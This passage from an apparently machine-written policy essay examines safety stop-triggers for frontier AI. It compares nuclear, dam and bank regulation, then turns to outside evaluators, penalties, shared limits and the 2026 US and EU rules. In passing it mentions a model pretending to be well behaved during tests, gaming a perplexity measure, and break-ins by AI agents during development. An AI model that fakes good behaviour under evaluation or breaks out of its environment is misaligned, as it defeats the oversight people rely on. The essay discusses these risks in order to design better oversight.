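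One of these reactors was Davis-Besse in Ohio. The inspection required a shutdown, and the reactor's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down at the end of 2001, but then settled for 16 February. In March, workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick had been holding in the pressure.

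The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. The report also found that NRC staff had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough. The NRC's chairman rejected these findings.

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million. The regulator had therefore relied partly on information from the company that would lose most from a shutdown when it relaxed its deadline. FirstEnergy gained 47 more days of operation, but the reactor then stayed shut for two years, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million.

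### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Vale's iron-ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required an engineer's declaration that such dams were stable, and the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had signed the declaration twice in 2018.

Engineers judge a dam by its safety factor:

safety factor = strength of the material ÷ strength needed to hold the dam up

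A dam fails when its factor of safety, the ratio of its strength to the load on it, falls below 1. For a sudden failure, in which wet waste loses its strength before the water can drain away, engineers customarily require at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD had calculated 1.09 for the dam. At 1.3, the material could be 23 percent weaker than estimated before the dam gave way (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), compared with only 8 percent at 1.09.

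Brazilian prosecutors accused Vale of replacing another firm that would not certify the dam. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Vale obtained fraudulent certificates and misled investors. Vale settled the case for $55.9 million in 2023. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

Vale had the signature the rule required, so nobody had to waive the rule, but the signature did not show the number. After the collapse, Brazil's mining regulator made 1.3 compulsory for this calculation.

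### Capital triggers for US banks

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings banks stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses.

| Bank's capital | What has to happen |
|---|---|
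| Below 8% of assets, weighted by risk | The bank submits a plan to rebuild its capital and limits its growth |
| Below 6% of assets, weighted by risk | Supervisors impose stronger measures, such as making the bank raise money or replace its managers |
| 2% of total assets or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Supervisors close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, unless they can justify another course |

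The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined the results in June 2011. Every bank that failed after going through this process because of falling capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

The GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and its bad loans will eventually lose it 10. It records these losses gradually, as borrowers stop paying. When it has recorded 6, its reported capital is 2, or just over 2 percent of its remaining assets, and supervisors are about to close it. But another 4 of losses are still to come, so even supervisors who follow the rule exactly will act too late, when the bank is already 2 short of what it owes.

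Supervisors had put most of the failed banks on watch lists long before closing them. The GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers based on earlier signs of trouble.

The failures at Davis-Besse and the banks need different remedies. A more independent regulator might have kept to the December deadline at Davis-Besse. At the banks, supervisors obeyed the capital rule, but the number it relied on moved too late, so neither more independence nor heavier penalties for disobedience would have helped. An AI company that faithfully stopped after a set number of serious incidents would also act too late. An earlier measure would solve this, but it would need protection from the people who want to carry on.

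### Giving the reading to an outsider

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders assess its risks. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

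Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company lists four things an outside evaluator needs:

- the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be well behaved
- financial and operational independence
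- access to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work
- freedom to publish

Such an evaluator would have made it much harder for FirstEnergy to mislead its regulator. Someone inside the company can compare what it reports with what its staff are doing, and can see models the public can't. Critics mostly object to the arrangement's size and limits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

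METR also has no access to details of model architecture. Under a perplexity limit, an auditor might need those details to tell whether an unusual design was a way of gaming the score. In thezvi's view, the AI companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. A company can also decline a test altogether. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model.

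Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and Brumadinho shows the risk in that. Suppose each of three competent auditors has a 30 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A company that must accept the first auditor's answer gets a wrong pass 30 percent of the time. If it can go from one auditor to the next until one passes the model, that rises to 66 percent (1 − 0.7³).

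Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A government or industry body could assign AI evaluators in the same way, although it would have few to choose from at first because few organisations have the skills.

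An outside evaluator's finding also has to lead to action. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic still decides whether it agrees and what to do. The arrangement would be stronger if the company promised in advance to treat the evaluator's finding as final.

### Delaying changes to the rule

Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. If such changes took effect only after a waiting period, there would be less reason to suspect that they were made to allow a release.

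The delay before a change to a trigger takes effect has to be longer than the warning the company gets that the trigger will fire. Suppose a trigger fires at a time horizon of 16 hours, and the time horizon doubles every four months. A company whose model reaches 8 hours has about four months' warning. If changes take effect after three months, the company can still loosen the trigger in time. If they take effect after a year, it would have to act when its model was at 2 hours, when managers know much less about which product the trigger will stop.

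However, a delay also preserves mistakes, such as a threshold based on a test that later proves faulty. The delay should therefore apply only to changes that loosen the rule, and the rule needs a separate provision for faulty tests.

A board that can amend the rule can usually amend the waiting period too. To prevent this, a company could put the waiting period in a contract with its evaluator, or require consent from people with no financial stake. Anthropic already has such a body, the trust that elects most of its board. A law would be even harder for the company to change.

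### Making a breach expensive

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of detection × fine > gain from carrying on

Suppose a six-week stop would cost a company $1 billion and a breach has a 50% chance of being discovered. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make stopping the less expensive choice. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small to do that, although a prosecution could also damage the company's reputation.

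The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would come to about $67 billion over a full year, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. The actual limit would be lower because the company is growing fast and its revenue was much smaller the year before.

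Better detection reduces the fine a regulator needs. If outside evaluators working inside the company would notice nine breaches in ten, a fine of about $1.1 billion would deter as much as a $2 billion fine with a 50% chance of detection. Regulators should therefore combine penalties with outside evaluation.

Higher fines would also give companies more reason to keep their promises vague. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its better-known policy, and worries that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A regulator can avoid this problem only if it writes the requirement itself.

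### Setting the level by law

Brazil's regulator set the 1.3 safety factor, and Congress set the 2 percent capital level. A company can't change a number set this way the week before a launch, and the same number applies to every competitor.

The argument against having officials set the trigger is that they may choose the wrong number or take too long to choose it. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Models can improve several-fold in that time. A law can reduce this problem by specifying the parts of the trigger and the burden of proof, and requiring an agency to set the number and review it every few months.

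Without such a law, governments improvise. When the US government suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it used export controls, which exist for another purpose. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. They want Congress to create an expert agency because ordinary laws and regulations are more stable and accountable than private bargaining. An official can act quickly in an unforeseen case but can also give way quickly, as NRC staff did.

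Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a review body that would fall between law and self-regulation. It would be based on FINRA, which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, and the review would later become a condition of selling them. This would bring in technical expertise sooner than a new agency could, but the industry would be paying for its own inspectors.

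Any legal limit also has to apply before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that rules on public releases would not have covered the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which happened during development and testing. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said in September that the industry's older safety policies had focused on finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a safety argument before large reinforcement learning runs.

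### Sharing one limit with rivals

Even an honest company has trouble keeping a promise that its rivals haven't made. In this invented example, two companies have each built a model that is past a danger threshold. Each model that goes ahead brings a 10 percent chance of an accident costing *both* companies 40, through lawsuits, lost trust and emergency regulation. That is an expected loss of 4 for each company, for each model. If both continue, each earns 10. If both stop, each earns 8 from its older products. If only one continues, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. The table gives one company's result after accident costs:

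| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 10 − 8 = 2 | 14 − 4 = 10 |
| Company stops | 2 − 4 = −2 | 8 |

The company does better by continuing, whether its rival continues (2 rather than −2) or stops (10 rather than 8). The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets 2, although each would get 8 if both stopped.

If a company keeps its promise to stop while its rival continues, the company's payoff falls from 2 to −2 and the rival's rises from 2 to 10. Managers then have a strong reason to look for an override, and investors have a reason to support them. Stopping still removes one of the two chances of an accident, but the company bears the whole burden of stopping and gets only part of the benefit.

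Now suppose both companies accept the same limit, and anyone who breaks it can expect to lose P in penalties:

| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 2 − P | 10 − P |
| Company stops | −2 | 8 |

If P is more than 4, stopping is best whatever the rival does. If P is between 2 and 4, stopping is best only for a company that expects its rival to stop as well. With P at 3, for example, a company whose rival continues gets −1 by continuing and −2 by stopping, so it continues. If the rival stops, the company gets 7 by continuing and 8 by stopping, so it stops. If P is less than 2, continuing is best whatever the rival does, just as it is without the shared limit.

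In the middle range, the outcome depends on whether companies can see what their rivals are doing, and at present they often can't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Evaluators inside every company could provide this information, so they would be useful even if the penalties were fairly small.

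The example also explains why a company may stop alone for a short time. A company gains by stopping alone if the sales it gives up are worth less than 4, its own expected loss from an accident with its model. Here it gives up 8, but a six-week delay might lose far fewer sales than a stop with no end date. The calculation leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else, which is the main reason not to leave the decision to the companies.

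Antitrust law may prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei asked in September for a narrow exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned of "moat digging", meaning rules that keep smaller competitors out. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. That is true of outside audits and safety arguments, but much less clear for an agreement not to train a model. If a law sets the limit, companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other.

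A national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei answers that export controls can preserve the American lead while companies slow down. Even so, foreign competition limits how long a purely American stop could last before its supporters came under heavy pressure to end it.

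### What exists in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, large AI developers in Europe and the United States had legal duties, but none of the main rules set a level of capability at which they had to stop:

| Rule | In force | Main duty | Penalty | Level at which work must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
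| California's frontier AI law | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million for each violation | None; the company writes its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | None; the company writes its own |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | None | None |

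The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can use these powers without waiting for a threshold, but no threshold obliges it to act. Supervisors of American savings banks had much the same freedom in the 1980s.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The state laws make a company's own promises legally binding, so ignoring a trigger it has promised becomes riskier, but leaving a trigger out of its promises does not.

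Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes as an agreement to carry out independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, so a company that skips an evaluation faces only criticism.

Congress was considering several bills but had passed none. The closest to a trigger is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

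"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet, because an official would have to argue, against a company with more data and more engineers, that disaster was close. The NRC's staff failed to order a shutdown even under an easier standard. A measured threshold would spare the official from having to argue how close disaster was.

An earlier draft from the same sponsors, published in June, would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year and to identify the thresholds at which their models could cause large-scale harm. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* called this ban probably the most controversial part, because states could no longer pass stronger safety rules. If the federal trigger had been weak, states could not have required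 a stronger one.

### Two proposals of 30 November

On the day he announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei also outlined a federal law. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards for the industry.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out Amodei's five principles. Companies would assess a model's risks before training, internal use and release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban a dangerous one. Evaluators would work inside each company. A waiting period would slow the use of new models to build their successors. Finally, the law would restrain the most capable models, either by capping the computing power companies spend on new capabilities or by forbidding models to pass a set level without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, which makes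 this last principle a trigger.

| Part of the trigger | Amodei's law | Altman and Brockman's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A level of capability, with no measure named | Perplexity, with other evaluations |
| Threshold | A government agency would set it | None yet |
| Who takes the reading | Agencies or licensed organisations | Nobody named |
| Action | No training or deployment past the level without safeguards | No progress past the level without safeguards |
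| Condition for going on | Adequate safeguards | Sufficient safeguards, judged at first on whether people can monitor the model |
| Enforcement | By law | None named |

Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum, so that states can be stricter. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the rules. That would give a company a reason to stop when it knows of a danger that the official measure does not capture.

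Critics doubt both the plan and Amodei, its sponsor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, as saying that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from "dramatically accelerating". The waiting periods are short, but the last principle could slow progress a great deal if the agency chose a low threshold, which the outline doesn't require. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

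Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points to Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft after it leaked. Bullock proposes a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

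David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public. Anthropic could still gain from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller companies can't. An exemption for small developers would weaken that objection, as long as it also depended on what their models could do.

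In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against letting a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that its model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A safety margin partly answers this by moving the stopping point back. The harder of his objections to answer is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to say yes. Both November proposals have this weakness, because "adequate" and "sufficient" safeguards have no definite meaning until someone specifies a test.

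Altman and Brockman's statement leaves more undecided. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. They accept that interpreting the standards will need "some degree of judgment", but don't say whose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the statement doesn't settle how the limits would be enforced or what governments' role would be. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity scores, because the company measured them on its own private code.

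OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific. It suggested that developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capability, with a new organisation to back the agreement. OpenAI also expected a need for an international authority that could inspect systems above a certain threshold and restrict their use. The 2026 statement adds a proxy but does not specify who would carry out inspections.

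OpenAI's record on legislation is another reason to ask for details. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, writes that in 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have required developers to submit safety plans and made them liable for catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the new proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

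Of the two, Amodei's proposal would better protect a trigger from commercial pressure, because the company would control neither the threshold nor the power to block a release. Its prospects are uncertain: Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), but Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and could veto a bill.

### A checklist for any published trigger

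1. Does the rule name a measure, a number and the exact way to run the test?
2. Does the number move early enough to leave time to act before the harm?
3. Who takes the reading, who chose and paid them, and can they publish a bad result?
4. If the result is unclear or the test breaks, does work stop or continue?
5. What stops, how quickly, and does that include models only the company's staff use?
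6. Who can override the stop, and does the override become public and expire?
7. If the company loosens the rule, does it have to wait longer than the warning it gets before a stop?
8. Would breaking the rule cost the company more than obeying it?
9. What must the company show before it restarts, and who outside the company confirms it?
10. Do its main rivals face the same limit, and can each see whether the others obey it?
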